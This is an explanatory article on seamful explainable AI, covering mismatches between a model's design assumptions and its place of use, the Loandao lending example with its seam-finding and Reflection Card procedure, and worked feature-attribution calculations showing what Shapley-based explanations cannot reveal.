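# Seamful explainable AI: showing users where a model's assumptions do not fit the place it is used

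## Seams, model assumptions and places of use

Seamful explainable AI is an approach to designing AI systems that advise people such as doctors and loan officers. Every such system rests on assumptions about the place where people will use it, and some of those assumptions turn out to be false. In *Seamful XAI*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2022) proposed finding these mismatches and selecting some of them to show to users, who can then judge when to follow the system's advice, when to reject it and when to use its output in some other way.

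The 43 AI practitioners and users they interviewed included two industry researchers, who described software that plans radiation treatment for cancer. The model had learned from North American data with widely varying annotations, and doctors in South Asia faced pressure from their organisations to accept it because it came from the United States. South Asian clinics normally give a higher dose at each session because machines and electricity often fail, whereas a plan based on American practice depends on the equipment running whenever the patient comes in. The case illustrates how such plans could fail, but nobody measured their outcomes.

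The mismatch in this story is a seam, a gap between what the makers of an AI system assumed when they designed and built it and what is true where people use it. Ehsan and Liao's group call the conditions where a model is used the deployment context, which includes the data, rules, workflows, equipment and people there. A seam differs from a programming error because the software may be doing exactly what its makers intended. A seam also depends on where the model is used, so the same planning software would have no seam about power cuts in Toronto.

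### Seamless and seamful design

The terms "seamless" and "seamful" design predate their use in AI, and the standard example is a map of Wi-Fi coverage. Seamless design hides a system's workings and limits so that people can use it without thinking about them. If the Wi-Fi is weak in parts of a building, users would discover a dead zone only when a call drops. Seamful design deliberately chooses which seams to show and which to hide, so that users can act on them. A room-by-room map of signal strength shows people where to sit, even though it doesn't improve the network.

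Hengesbach (2022) traces the debate over the two ideals to Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at the Xerox PARC laboratory who worked on "ubiquitous computing", the idea that each person would one day use many small computers spread through their surroundings. Weiser's slides for the talk *Building Invisible Interfaces* (1994) list "seamless" as a misleading concept. He argued that making everything the same is easy, but letting everything be itself alongside other things is hard, and his goal was "seamful systems, with beautiful seams". In the same slides, he also praised invisible technology, such as a good pencil that stays out of the way of the writing. The two positions are compatible because a tool can go unnoticed without being made the same as every other tool.

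Much of the field adopted only the part of Weiser's idea about invisibility. Chalmers and MacColl, in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*, quoted IBM and a European research programme to show how that invisibility had become a requirement for seamless integration. They had made the same mistake in their own museum system, which let a visitor walking through a Glasgow exhibition share the tour with people who joined through virtual reality and the web. Ultrasonic sensors located the visitor to within about half a metre 50 per cent of the time and within 1.83 metres 95 per cent of the time, but the display showed one exact position, which jumped by up to two metres and sometimes left the companions unsure what they were all looking at. Chalmers and MacColl concluded that an area on the map might have served people better than a point.

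Users who know about a gap can also use it to their advantage. In *Picking Pockets on the Lawn*, Barkhuus, Chalmers and colleagues built an outdoor game around moving in and out of Wi-Fi coverage. Players collect virtual coins, some of them beyond the network's reach, and score only after uploading them to a server.

These arguments do not justify showing every seam. Chalmers and MacColl give the example of a mobile phone, which shows signal strength in bars but normally hides the handover between transmitters because few callers could act on that information. Inman and Ribes (2019) surveyed the debate and rejected the view that seamful and seamless design are rivals. No system reveals everything, so designers have to decide which boundaries to show and which to hide, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens*.

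When seamful design is applied to AI, some seams become harder to detect automatically. A phone can measure its own signal, but a treatment-planning program has no way to detect that the clinic's power fails on Tuesdays.

### How assumptions fail

Suppose X is the input a model receives and Y is the outcome it should predict. The training examples follow a distribution P, and the cases met in use follow a distribution Q. Training chooses a model with a small average error under P, but users experience its average error under Q. Each distribution splits into two factors. For P, this is P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X), where P(X) describes how often each kind of case occurs and P(Y|X) describes how likely each outcome is for that kind of case. Either factor can differ between training and use, and any such difference is commonly called "distribution shift".

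**Changed inputs.** Here P(X) and Q(X) differ, but a given case would still lead to the same outcome in both places. The model is then used on kinds of cases that were rare or absent in its training data. Such differences are common even among rich hospitals. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared three intensive-care databases in pairs. Depending on the pair, between 18 and 29 of 48 time-varying patient measurements differed significantly in all four of mean, variance, minimum and maximum. Significance tests on large databases also flag small differences, so these counts are better evidence of how common the shifts are than of how much they matter.

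*SAGE* (2026) measured how far performance can fall in a case similar to the radiotherapy story. Researchers trained image classifiers on two European collections of endoscopy pictures and tested them on pictures from South Asia. They used the F1 score, which combines missed findings and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1. For models trained on one of the collections, it fell by 0.75 with one network design and by 0.67 with another. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because the collections sorted findings into different classes and the researchers had to map one scheme onto the other.

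**A changed relation.** Here P(Y|X) and Q(Y|X) differ, so two patients with identical records face different risks in different places. *Development and validation of predictive risk models for sight threatening diabetic retinopathy* gives an example. Its fullest model estimates the risk that diabetes will damage a patient's sight. Given one patient who has the condition and one who does not, the model ranks the pair correctly about 82 per cent of the time in an Indian dataset, nearly as often as in the data on which the researchers developed it. But the Indian dataset had only 0.43 times as many cases as the model predicted. The prediction was based on those patients' own inputs, so a different mix of patients would not by itself explain the gap. The model would have worked well for deciding whom to examine first, but a clinic that used it to budget for treatments would have planned for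 more than twice as many as it needed. After the researchers recalibrated the model, the ratio of actual to predicted cases was 1.03.

Repairs can also fail, as several did in *When Validation Fails* (2025), a study of blood-pressure prediction. The model explained about a quarter of the variation in its home data (an R² of 0.248). On data from elsewhere, using only the inputs that both sides had recorded, its R² was −0.115, worse than predicting the average for everybody. The study attributes this partly to inputs that share a name across hospitals but differ in meaning. Laboratories use different reference ranges, and staff record vital signs at different intervals and code drugs differently.

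Sometimes the Y in the training data is only a proxy for what users care about. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that suggested cancer treatments, took in millions of pages of medical text, but *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine* points out that its recommendations came from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, who taught it how they would treat patients of a given description. It therefore learned one hospital's choices, and hospitals in India adopted it as a guide to what would be best for their patients. This gap exists even where P and Q are identical, because a perfect imitation of the New York doctors would repeat whatever they got wrong. Such gaps are also common. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, lists twenty medical models in a table and marks only four, all of them small, as having learned from real treatment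 outcomes, with a qualified mark for a fifth. Most of the others learned from sources such as publications, guidelines and sets of questions and answers.

**A missing fact.** Call it Z: something that affects the outcome and that a person on the spot may know, but that the model never receives. Doctors who tried "Brilliant Doctor", a diagnostic aid from the Chinese company Baidu, blamed some of its poor recommendations on missing information about patients' income and insurance, according to *Artificial intelligence for strengthening healthcare systems in low- and middle-income countries*. A model without Z can only learn an average over its values,

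P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, Z = z) × P(Z = z|X), summed over every value z,

and two things follow. Within one town, an insured and an uninsured patient with the same symptoms get the same advice. And if fewer patients have insurance in the next town, the average itself is wrong there, even though insurance works the same way in both. What looks from outside like a changed relation may be a missing fact whose frequency has changed.

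**Workflow and policy.** Ehsan and colleagues built their main example with loan officers. A bank last updated its lending model in 2020, when applicants could have at most three active loans. In 2021 the regulator raised the limit to five. Ahmed, a good customer with four loans, applies, and the system rejects him. The right decision for a person with four loans has flipped, which can be written as a new Q(Y|X). On the day the rule changed, however, the change appeared only in the text of the regulation, and the bank had no past decisions from which to estimate the new relation.

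Other mismatches affect whether people can act on a correct output. Some treatments Watson suggested were too expensive or unavailable at local hospitals. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a review of 26 studies of the program, reports that Watson's agreement with local doctors ranged from 23 to 96 per cent and was generally lower where patients had limited access to the recommended therapies. Agreement was 49 per cent for 185 stomach cancers in South Korea, which Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors* links to differences between Korean guidelines and the New York hospital's.

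Geography is a poor guide to where such a gap will appear. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports that agreement with local doctors in India ranged from 81 per cent for colon cancer to 96 per cent for lung cancer. Such agreement is not the same as good treatment, but these figures are a reason to ask which particular assumption fails rather than assume that a model from far away must fit badly.

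The distinctions matter because different people can notice each failure. A data scientist can detect changed inputs from the incoming records alone. A changed relation can be detected only once local outcomes are known, which in medicine can take years. The loan officer or the doctor is likely to be the first to know about the new lending rule or the patient's lack of insurance, but may not realize that the model doesn't account for it.

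### Why explanations look beyond the model

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops techniques, concepts and processes to help people understand the reasons behind an AI system's decisions. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) defines XAI in similar terms and treats an explanation broadly as an answer to a why-question. Most of the field has looked for that answer inside the model, in the weight it gives to each input or the rules it follows.

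In the loan case that is not enough. Nadia, the officer handling Ahmed's application, finds nothing odd in the system's explanation and has no reason to, because it may be accurate. A program computes the explanation from the model and Ahmed's data, and neither includes the 2021 regulation. An officer who already knew the new limit might connect it to the number of loans listed as a reason for refusal, but she would first have to suspect that the explanation left something out, and then supply it herself.

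Human-centred XAI starts from what the person needs to do, so it also tries to explain the organisation around the model. Ehsan and Riedl, who work in this branch of the field, describe a salesman, Aziz, whose pricing tool recommends a bid and lists the main factors behind it, including sales targets, costs and the prices other clients paid. He makes the bid and the client walks out. It would have helped him to know that most of his colleagues had rejected the tool's recommendation, or that a director had sold the product at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts. Seams extend this reasoning by helping a user understand why the model could not take something into account, which a list of the factors it did use does not explain.

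A team that suspects a mismatch between its model and the place of use can respond in four ways. It can show the mismatch to users, as Seamful XAI recommends, using that paper's procedure for tracing imagined failures back to their causes. It can explain the model's computation, for instance by feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to one output. It can document the training data and the model's known limits, and leave readers to compare them with their own circumstances. Or it can remove the mismatch before anyone uses the system, by changing the model or the task, or by deciding not to deploy the system.

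## Showing the mismatch to the user

Ehsan and colleagues argue for showing users mismatches, or seams, because no team can remove them all. A lending system combines parts that different people made for different purposes, such as a dataset, a model, a bank's procedures and a regulator's rules, and any of these can change while the others stay the same. Ehsan and colleagues add that developers may know about a seam and still be unable to repair it, because regulation can delay a model update after the organisation's own policy has changed. They want the loan officer to have the information because she is there when an output turns out to be wrong, while the developers are unlikely to be.

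Knowing about a mismatch helps the user even if nobody can repair the model. A product manager who tried the study's procedure gave the example of a change in regulation. A user who knows that the model doesn't capture the change can't fix the model, but she understands why it fails and where to start investigating. The study describes this as turning an "unknown unknown" into a "known unknown". If she didn't know about the mismatch, she would have no reason to investigate.

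The argument from inevitability is incomplete because a particular seam may be fixable, even though some will always remain. The bank in the lending example could presumably retrain its model. The case for telling users about a seam is strongest in the weeks or months between the change that causes it and its repair, and when the model lacks facts that no update could supply because nobody records them.

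### "Why" and "why not"

Ehsan and colleagues also claim that seams help answer a different question from most explanation techniques. One academic researcher they interviewed said that the usual techniques supply "the 'why-part'" and that seams help with "the 'why-not' part", meaning why the system could not take something into account. The researcher's example was bias among the people who label training data. Someone who knows about this bias can expect unfair decisions to result, even when every factor listed in an explanation looks reasonable.

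Here, a "why not" question asks why the model's assumptions don't fit the place it is used. A rejected applicant who asks "why not approve me?" usually wants to know something else, which is what would have changed the result, and the model alone can often answer that. In Ahmed's case, a list of factors could show Nadia that his four active loans counted against him. The program didn't treat four loans as acceptable because the limit rose after the bank's last update, and she couldn't learn that from the model's weights.

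The seam gives her a reason to doubt rejections of people with four loans in general, but Ahmed's income might also be too low, and the seam alone can't show which of the two led to his rejection. To find out, she also needs an explanation of the model's computation. Ehsan and colleagues present seams as an extension of explainable AI, and the lending case illustrates why the two kinds of explanation work better together.

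Another reason to show seams is that people can describe them without inspecting the model's internals. Ehsan and Riedl emphasized this when they extended the argument to large language models. Outsiders cannot inspect commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, and Ehsan and Riedl doubt that most people could use what they found inside. They ask what a high-school student who wants help with homework would do with the knowledge of what activates neuron 2142. A plain statement of where the system is unreliable might be more useful to the student.

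This advantage is smaller than it seems. Describing the lending seam requires knowing when the developers last updated the model and which rule was in force then, even though it doesn't require the model's weights. A bank that buys its model would have to get those facts from the vendor, who could keep them as private as the weights.

### How the idea reached AI

A year before the lending study, Ehsan and Riedl brought seamful design into explainable AI with a different idea of what a seam was. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) examines the harm that explanations can do even when nobody intends to manipulate the user. As one remedy, it suggests seamful explanations, in which designers reveal some things and conceal others so that people stop and reflect. Its example is an interactive counterfactual, a display that lets the user change an input and see what the system would then have recommended.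 With such a display, Nadia could lower Ahmed's active loans from four to three and see whether the rejection turned into an approval.

In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) approached seamful design through the study of organisations. They drew on Karl Weick's theory of sensemaking, which describes how people make sense of surprising events and tend to settle for a plausible explanation when an accurate one would take more work. A smooth interface makes that easier, because a doctor who sees a neat explanation beside a diagnosis has little reason to look further. Kaur and colleagues therefore suggested prompting the doctor to look at patients with similar inputs but different diagnoses. They took the idea from organisations such as air traffic control and nuclear power plants, whose staff avoid disasters partly by being reluctant to simplify what they see.

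The same paper lists things a doctor would not learn from an explanation based on input features. The patient may belong to a group with little training data, or the nurses may have noticed relevant symptoms in the visiting family. Both would fit the later definition of a seam quite well. But Kaur and colleagues offered them as reasons why explanations fall short, and used "seamful design" to mean showing people the complexity of a model's outputs and processes.

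Ehsan and colleagues, in a 2022 preprint that they published in 2024, redefined the seam as the mismatch between design and use. In the two earlier proposals, users look for rough places in the model's behaviour, such as the point where a recommendation flips or a case where two similar patients get different diagnoses.

The change affects who can produce the explanation. A program can compute a counterfactual or search its records for similar patients, and it can do so for each case. Suppose the counterfactual display had shown Nadia that Loandao, the lending program in the example, approves Ahmed with three loans and rejects him with four. She would know the model's cutoff, but she wouldn't know it was wrong unless she or someone else had read the 2021 regulation. Under the new definition, then, people have to write at least part of the explanation. They can include facts that appear nowhere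 in the model or its data, but every officer gets the same general warning for every applicant.

A prompt to reflect may be useful even when the system is working perfectly, but a seam is a factual claim about the system and its surroundings, so it can be false or go out of date. Once the bank retrains Loandao under the five-loan rule, a warning about the old limit will be wrong, and somebody has to remember to withdraw it.

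Finally, the new definition excludes some of what other writers call seamful. *The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026), on AI assistants that give walking directions in conversation, includes the example of an assistant that steers pedestrians towards sponsored places while praising the atmosphere of the route. The paper recommends seamful design, by which it means revealing complexities and imperfections to encourage critical thinking. In this case, the assistant would tell users about the sponsorship. Hidden sponsorship is a clear case of seamless design misleading people, but it would be hard to count as a seam in Ehsan and colleagues' sense, because the company is steering users deliberately and has made no false assumption about where they will use the assistant.

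Lincroft and colleagues have since applied the idea of a mismatch to the gap between a chat window and the language model behind it, noting that Ehsan and colleagues locate seams across a system's lifecycle rather than inside the model. The chat window shows a reply as one finished block of text, whereas the model makes a prediction at every position in the input and runs again for each new piece of text. Their tool lets users copy part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another and watch the output change.

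Older seamful designs often let people work on the mechanism itself, or at least move around it, as the players in the Wi-Fi game did. When a model doesn't fit the setting where it is used, the user can seldom change the model or the setting. Nadia, for example, can't change or get around a banking regulation. She can change her own decision about the output, and the procedure that Ehsan and colleagues devised is built around that decision.

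### Imagining the failure

The procedure works backwards from a failure to its causes, then selects the causes that a user ought to know about. In the study, participants used a shared online whiteboard to work through the fictional case of Nadia and Ahmed. Two other loan officers in the story, Marco and David, also use Loandao and have different amounts of experience.

The team begins by asking what could go wrong once people use the system. These problems are called breakdowns, and they can be technical failures, unfair treatment of a group, or slower changes such as officers losing the skill to judge an application themselves. Ehsan and colleagues ask the team to list several kinds of breakdown and to consider more than an ideal user who follows the ideal workflow, which is why the story includes Marco and David. Nadia knows Ahmed's record and is already uneasy about the rejection, but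 Marco has less experience and might simply accept it.

The team could write down two breakdowns for Ahmed's case: the bank refuses a customer it should have lent to, and the officer accepts the refusal because nothing on the screen makes her doubt it. The second is over-reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong. It is worth listing separately because it could harm the bank even if wrong rejections were rare.

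Starting from failures follows the older literature on seamful design, in which people discover seams when something stops working. It also makes the team's task manageable. A team can work through the assumptions that might lead to one wrongly refused loan, but if asked to list every assumption behind a lending model, it would not know when to stop.

### Tracing it to an assumption

Next, the team members ask what they, as developers and designers, might do to make the breakdown happen. Ehsan and Riedl admit that this seems counter-intuitive, but argue that people give more concrete answers when they have a goal than when they face an open-ended problem.

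By doing nothing, the bank's team did much the same as a team that wanted Loandao to turn away good customers like Ahmed without anyone noticing. Without writing any faulty code, such a team could train the model on decisions made under one set of rules, keep using it after the rules changed, and give the officers an explanation that listed the applicant's details but left out the date of the last update.

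The team goes through six stages in the life of an AI system so that its search doesn't concentrate on one kind of cause. At each stage, the team asks what it expected and what may be true instead. The lending case might look like this.

| Stage | What the team expected | What may be true in use |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Past applicants resemble future ones | The data are skewed towards some kinds of applicant |
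| Model training | The model takes account of the whole application | It relies too heavily on one input, such as the credit score |
| Model testing | Good results on past cases will carry over | The past cases come from the years of the three-loan limit |
| Inputs in use | An applicant has one consistent credit history | Reports from different credit bureaus conflict |
| Use of outputs | Officers check the advice before acting on it | Less experienced officers accept it unchecked |
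| Updates and maintenance | The rules of 2020 still apply | The regulator raised the limit to five in 2021 |

Study participants suggested the entries on skewed data, excessive weight on credit scores and conflicting reports. The entries on testing and on the use of outputs illustrate what a team might add for Ahmed.

A single fact can affect more than one stage. The three-loan limit shaped both the decisions in the training data and the test cases, so the model could have scored well in testing and still been wrong about Ahmed. Placing the seam under updates is still useful, because that is when somebody could have noticed the new rule and acted. A data scientist who works on lending systems told Ehsan and colleagues that the stages help with accountability, since team members can see who is responsible for what.

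The last task in this part of the procedure is to describe the seam in words a user can understand. Ehsan and colleagues recommend stating the expectation, then the reality, and treating the difference as the seam. Georgia Tech's *New Strategic Design Approach Focuses on Turning AI Mistakes into User Benefits* quotes Ehsan applying this formula to lending: the expectation is that the system works for everyone, and the reality is that it doesn't. That version is too broad to help Nadia. So is "data and model drift", which one participant put on the board as a seam, because an officer who reads it still doesn't know which applications to check. The version with three loans and five loans is specific enough for her to compare with the file on her desk.

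### Choosing what to show

By this point the team may have a long list, and an officer who had to read all of it before each decision would probably stop reading. The third step is to select. Ehsan and colleagues break "user agency", the user's ability to act on her own judgement, into three goals and attach a question to each:

- **Actionability:** does the information help the user act on the recommendation in an informed way?
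- **Contestability:** does it give her what she needs to justify saying no to the system?
- **Appropriation:** does it help her adapt the output to a use that the designers did not provide for?

A seam that serves at least one of these goals is a candidate for the Reflection Card, a small panel that designers can put into the system's interface. The other seams can stay hidden. The team has to argue for each seam it places on the card and mark it with a sticker for every goal it serves. If too many seams qualify, the team can rank them by the number of stickers. In the study, the researchers told participants to treat space on the card as scarce.

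The outdated limit meets all three criteria. Nadia can act on it by sending the application to a colleague for a second look. She can contest the rejection by citing a regulation, which will carry more weight with her manager than a feeling that Ahmed is a good customer. Appropriation is the least obvious, but she could enter three loans instead of four as an experiment, to see how Loandao rates the rest of Ahmed's application. She would then be using the program as a partial check, although its designers meant it to give a verdict. She would have to keep the result out of the official record because it understates his debts.

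The other seams do less well. The seam about conflicting credit reports helps with actionability, because an officer who knows about the problem can suggest that a customer have an error corrected, so the team might put it on the card too. The seam about the test cases matters a great deal to the developers, who should stop trusting their test results for people with four loans, but Nadia can do nothing with it that she can't already do with the seam about the limit. The team would probably hide it from her and keep it on its own list of things to fix.

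A card for Nadia might then read as follows (the wording is an illustration):

When Loandao rejects an applicant who has more than three active loans, a notice about the loan limit can help the user act, contest and adapt. The notice would explain that the model still uses a limit of three because the bank last updated it in 2020, but the limit has been five since 2021. The user can then compare the application with the current rule and ask for a manual review if the old limit may have affected the result.

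With this beside the rejection, Nadia can confirm that Ahmed has four loans and that the regulation allows it. If the system's explanation also lists the number of loans as a reason for the rejection, she has good reason to think the old limit caused it. She can then refer the application for manual underwriting, in which a person assesses the risk, and record why she did not follow the program. The underwriter may still turn Ahmed down for another reason, but not because of a rule that no longer exists.

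The line about what she can do goes a little further than the original procedure, which leaves the choice of action to the user. Some participants asked for recommended actions. One, an expert in responsible AI, thought they would help less experienced users and make decisions more consistent across a team. For someone like Marco, the line may be the most useful part of the card. But officers may follow the card's instruction without thinking, just as they might otherwise accept the model's output.

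Ahmed would not see any of this. Ehsan and colleagues specify that the user in their scenario is the loan officer and that the team should write its seams for her. According to Georgia Tech, Ehsan also thinks applicants should be able to contest a decision by citing known problems with the algorithm. A card for applicants would need different wording and would have to meet a different test, because an applicant can appeal but can't override the program or send his own file to an underwriter. It would also do more than the officer's card for an applicant whose loan officer had not read hers.

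### Where the procedure came from

The villain's question comes from engineering. Anticipatory Failure Determination is a technique for predicting failures. It belongs to TRIZ (a Russian acronym for "theory of inventive problem solving"), a collection of methods for solving technical problems. *The Anticipatory Failure Determination Fact Sheet* (1999) traces the technique to "subversion analysis", an earlier practice in which engineers used TRIZ to make a design fail instead of making it work. The fact sheet promotes a trademarked version of the technique as a supplement to conventional tools such as failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers consider how each part of a system could fail.

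Ehsan and colleagues note that engineers have used the technique in high-stakes fields such as nuclear power. That doesn't necessarily mean it will work as well for lending software. An engineer who tries to make a pump fail can rely on physics that won't change, but the team behind Loandao would have to guess what a regulator will do.

The two versions differ in when a team should run the exercise. Chybowski, Gawdzińska and Souchkov (2018), in *Applying the Anticipatory Failure Determination at a Very Early Stage*, used the engineering version while a system was still in the first stages of development. Ehsan and colleagues also want teams to start before deployment, but they recommend repeating the process afterwards, for instance every three months. Repetition is essential in the lending case, because in 2020 the team could only have written that the limit on loans might change one day.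 They could not have put the number five on Nadia's card until the regulator acted.

Ehsan and colleagues developed other parts of the procedure through four focus groups and four pilot studies. The focus groups included 11 practitioners and researchers who might use the process, from four technology companies and two universities, and helped settle the number of lifecycle stages. Three of the six stages cover what happens after release, because seams appear mostly in deployment. Technical accounts of model development usually give this period less attention. In the pilots, the prompts about expectation and reality made seams easier to write and more consistent between people.

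In seven sessions with 18 researchers, practitioners and users, the team considered scenarios from cybersecurity, radiation oncology, lending and hiring. It chose lending partly because people who had never worked in a bank still had some experience of loans. Six loan officers who had used automated lending tools then helped write the story over nine sessions. They described mismatches they had met at work and provided a realistic list of the explanations their own systems display.

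These conversations are a reason to think that outdated rules and unhelpful explanations trouble loan officers as they do Nadia. They are weaker evidence that people using the procedure would find such problems without examples. The officers' stories helped the researchers write example seams, the same officers confirmed that the examples were useful, and the researchers then showed them to participants before asking them to find other seams. The examples included the category "shifting practices and policies", to which the outdated loan limit belongs. A bank's team without such examples would have a harder task than the 43 participants did, so it might not match their results.

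### What it adds to a list of harms

Many organisations already ask their staff to imagine what an AI system might do wrong, in impact assessments and ethics workshops. The first step of Ehsan and colleagues' procedure looks much the same. One user-experience researcher in the study complained that most frameworks for this exercise leave people with "a list of harms and no idea of what to do with them".

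At Ahmed's bank, an ordinary workshop might produce the entry "the system may reject qualified applicants". Everyone would agree, but it isn't clear who would act on it. The seamful procedure requires the team to name an assumption, the stage where it entered and the fact that contradicts it. Much of the benefit may come from this precision, which would be useful even to a team that never showed a seam to anyone.

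Ehsan and Riedl say the main difference is the last step, where the team turns some of the gaps it has found into information for users. A participant called this "two for the price of one". The team can repair the seams it is able to fix and tell users about the others. A bank would want to do both with the outdated limit, warning its officers at once and withdrawing the warning when the new model arrives.

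Some companies apparently use the process. Posner's *Inside the project to make AI explainable for all*, an article published by the university where Ehsan now teaches, reports that several Fortune 500 companies use it to stress-test their generative AI tools, and that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has incorporated it into its framework for responsible AI. Stress-testing corresponds to the first two steps, in which a team looks for failures and their causes. A company could do that thoroughly and still give its users nothing to read, so this kind of adoption is better evidence that the process helps teams find problems than that it helps explain AI to users.

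The selection step also lets an organisation hide what embarrasses it. Seamful design has always involved concealment, and the three questions about user agency are meant to limit this to what the user doesn't need. But Ehsan and colleagues also let a team rank the seams again, considering how well each fits the organisation's business goals or values. The card about the loan limit would do very well on the three questions, but in the second ranking a manager might object that it is a written admission that the bank has been applying a superseded rule for months.

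Participants anticipated this problem. One asked who would win if the product team's plans conflicted with the ethics team's, and others advised settling such differences before anyone starts moving seams onto the card. That advice helps only if the two teams can agree, and the procedure has no rule for when they can't. Nadia, who was not in the room, would have no way of knowing that a card had once existed.

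## Explaining the model's own computation

A program can explain a model's computation for every application as it arrives, without a workshop or anyone deciding what a loan officer should see. The usual method is feature attribution, which assigns each input a number for its contribution to one output. For Ahmed's rejection, it would produce one number each for his income, payment history and active loans, with the sign showing whether that input raised or lowered his score. Whether these numbers could have alerted Nadia to the outdated loan limit depends on what goes into the calculation.

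### Dividing the credit

Many attribution methods borrow a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, give it in this form:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S of inputs that leaves out i.

Here φᵢ is the share that goes to input i, and d is the number of inputs. S is a set of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and S ∪ {i} is the same set with i added. The value v(S) is the expected output given only the inputs in S, so the second bracket measures how much that expectation changes when i is added. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1.

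The first bracket is a weight. If we learn an applicant's details one at a time, in random order, the weight is the probability that we learn exactly those in S before i. An input's share is therefore the average change it makes over all possible orders.

Averaging matters when one input's effect depends on another. Suppose a model gives one point to applicants who have both a high income and a clean history, and nothing to anyone else. Comparing an applicant who has both with someone who has neither attributes half a point to each. Comparing the same applicant with someone who has only the high income attributes the whole point to the clean history. Sarpong and Commey use the algebraic version of this example to show that two attributions can differ without either being wrong, because they are based on different comparisons.

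Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, an input that never changes anything gets zero, and when two games are combined, their shares combine in the same way. SHAP, a popular family of methods, applies the formula to machine learning. The conditions don't specify how to treat an unknown input. A program can fill it in with values from the whole background population, or only from people who match the applicant on the known inputs. The two choices give the same result when the inputs are independent of one another, but can differ otherwise.

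Other techniques are simpler. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of that linear model serve as the explanation. A saliency map, mostly used for images, colours each pixel by how strongly a tiny change to it would affect the output. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision, such as one fewer active loan, without assigning a share of the output to each input.

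### Ahmed's application in numbers

Suppose that Loandao computes its score from three yes-or-no facts:

score = 2 (if income is high) + 3 (if the payment history is clean) − 6 (if there are more than three active loans)

The program approves anyone who scores 0 or above. Ahmed has a high income (+2), a clean history (+3) and four loans (−6), so he scores −1 and the program rejects him.

Suppose also that half of past applicants had high incomes, half had clean histories and one in ten had more than three loans, and that these facts are independent. The average score is then 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.1 = 1.9. This is the base value, and the attributions must add up to −2.9, the difference between it and Ahmed's score of −1.

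If one learns about his loans first, the expected score falls from 1.9 to −3.5, a drop of 5.4. If one learns about his income first, the expected score rises to 2.9, and the news about his loans then takes it down to −2.5, which is again a drop of 5.4. The order makes no difference because the score is a plain sum. For such models Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, give a shortcut, which is to multiply each input's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average:

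- **High income:** 2 × (1 − 0.5) = +1
- **Clean history:** 3 × (1 − 0.5) = +1.5
- **More than three active loans:** −6 × (1 − 0.1) = −5.4

The three shares add up to −2.9, as they should.

This list explains the score exactly, but it can mislead an officer about the decision. In this model, nobody with more than three loans can reach 0, even with the best income and history, and nobody with three or fewer can fall below it, so the number of loans alone determines the decision. If the program explained the decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and rejection as 0, income and history would each get 0 and the loans would get −0.9. An officer who sees +1 and +1.5 beside the −5.4 may wrongly believe that Ahmed's strengths could have outweighed his debts.

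### The same explanation in two worlds

Now the regulator raises the limit to five. Nobody retrains Loandao, Ahmed's file stays the same, and the bank still uses its old records as the background, so the attributions are still +1, +1.5 and −5.4. The explanation therefore doesn't show that the rejection, which used to follow the rules, now rests on a limit that no longer applies.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines an attribution method as any function Φ(f, μ, x), where f is the model, μ is the background data and x is the case to explain. These inputs do not include the regulation or Y, the outcome that the model ought to predict. If two settings share f, μ and x and differ only in the regulation, or only in how reliably people with four loans repay, Φ returns the same numbers for both, so it cannot reveal the difference. This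 applies to SHAP, LIME, saliency maps and any future method that fits the definition. It also applies to a counterfactual that a program computes from only the model and the case.

Adding the current legal limit to the model's inputs would not solve the bank's problem. The limit was three in every training case, so the model would have had no examples from which to learn what a limit of five should change.

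Developers of attribution tools accept this restriction. Mougan and colleagues state that their method cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, because that would require new cases with known outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) likewise treats estimating how far a model's performance has fallen on new data as infeasible without those outcomes or further assumptions about the change.

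### When the applicants change

A new rule can still affect the calculation through the background data. Once people are allowed to hold five loans, more of them will probably apply when they already have four. Suppose the share of applicants with more than three loans rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the bank updates its background data.

| Situation | Base value | High income | Clean history | More than three loans | Score |
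|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of three, old applicants | 1.9 | +1 | +1.5 | −5.4 | −1 |
| Limit of five, old applicants | 1.9 | +1 | +1.5 | −5.4 | −1 |
| Limit of five, new applicants | 0.7 | +1 | +1.5 | −4.2 | −1 |

A monitoring team that compared the last two rows would know that something had changed. Nadia, who sees only one application, would if anything be worse off, because Ahmed's loans now look less important, although they still decide his case and the rejection is just as wrong.

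Mougan and colleagues built a detector for such changes. It computes attributions for a set of older cases and a set of new ones, then trains a second model to tell the two sets apart. If the second model does no better than chance, the detector reports no change. In the loan example, with the old background, each applicant with more than three loans gets −5.4 for that input and everyone else gets +0.6. These attributions average zero over the old applicants and −1.2 over the new ones, a difference the second model could detect.

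Such a detector can detect changes that checking each input separately would miss. In one test with 50,000 simulated cases from each period, Mougan and colleagues kept the distribution of each of two inputs the same but made the inputs slightly correlated. Separate tests on the two inputs found no significant change (p = 0.33 and p = 0.60), whereas the same tests on their attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The detector can also avoid flagging a shift in an input that the model doesn't use. On real data, they trained a model on Californians in 2014 to predict whether a person's commute took more than 20 minutes, then applied it to other places in 2018. Puerto Rico differed most, and citizenship status contributed most to the difference.

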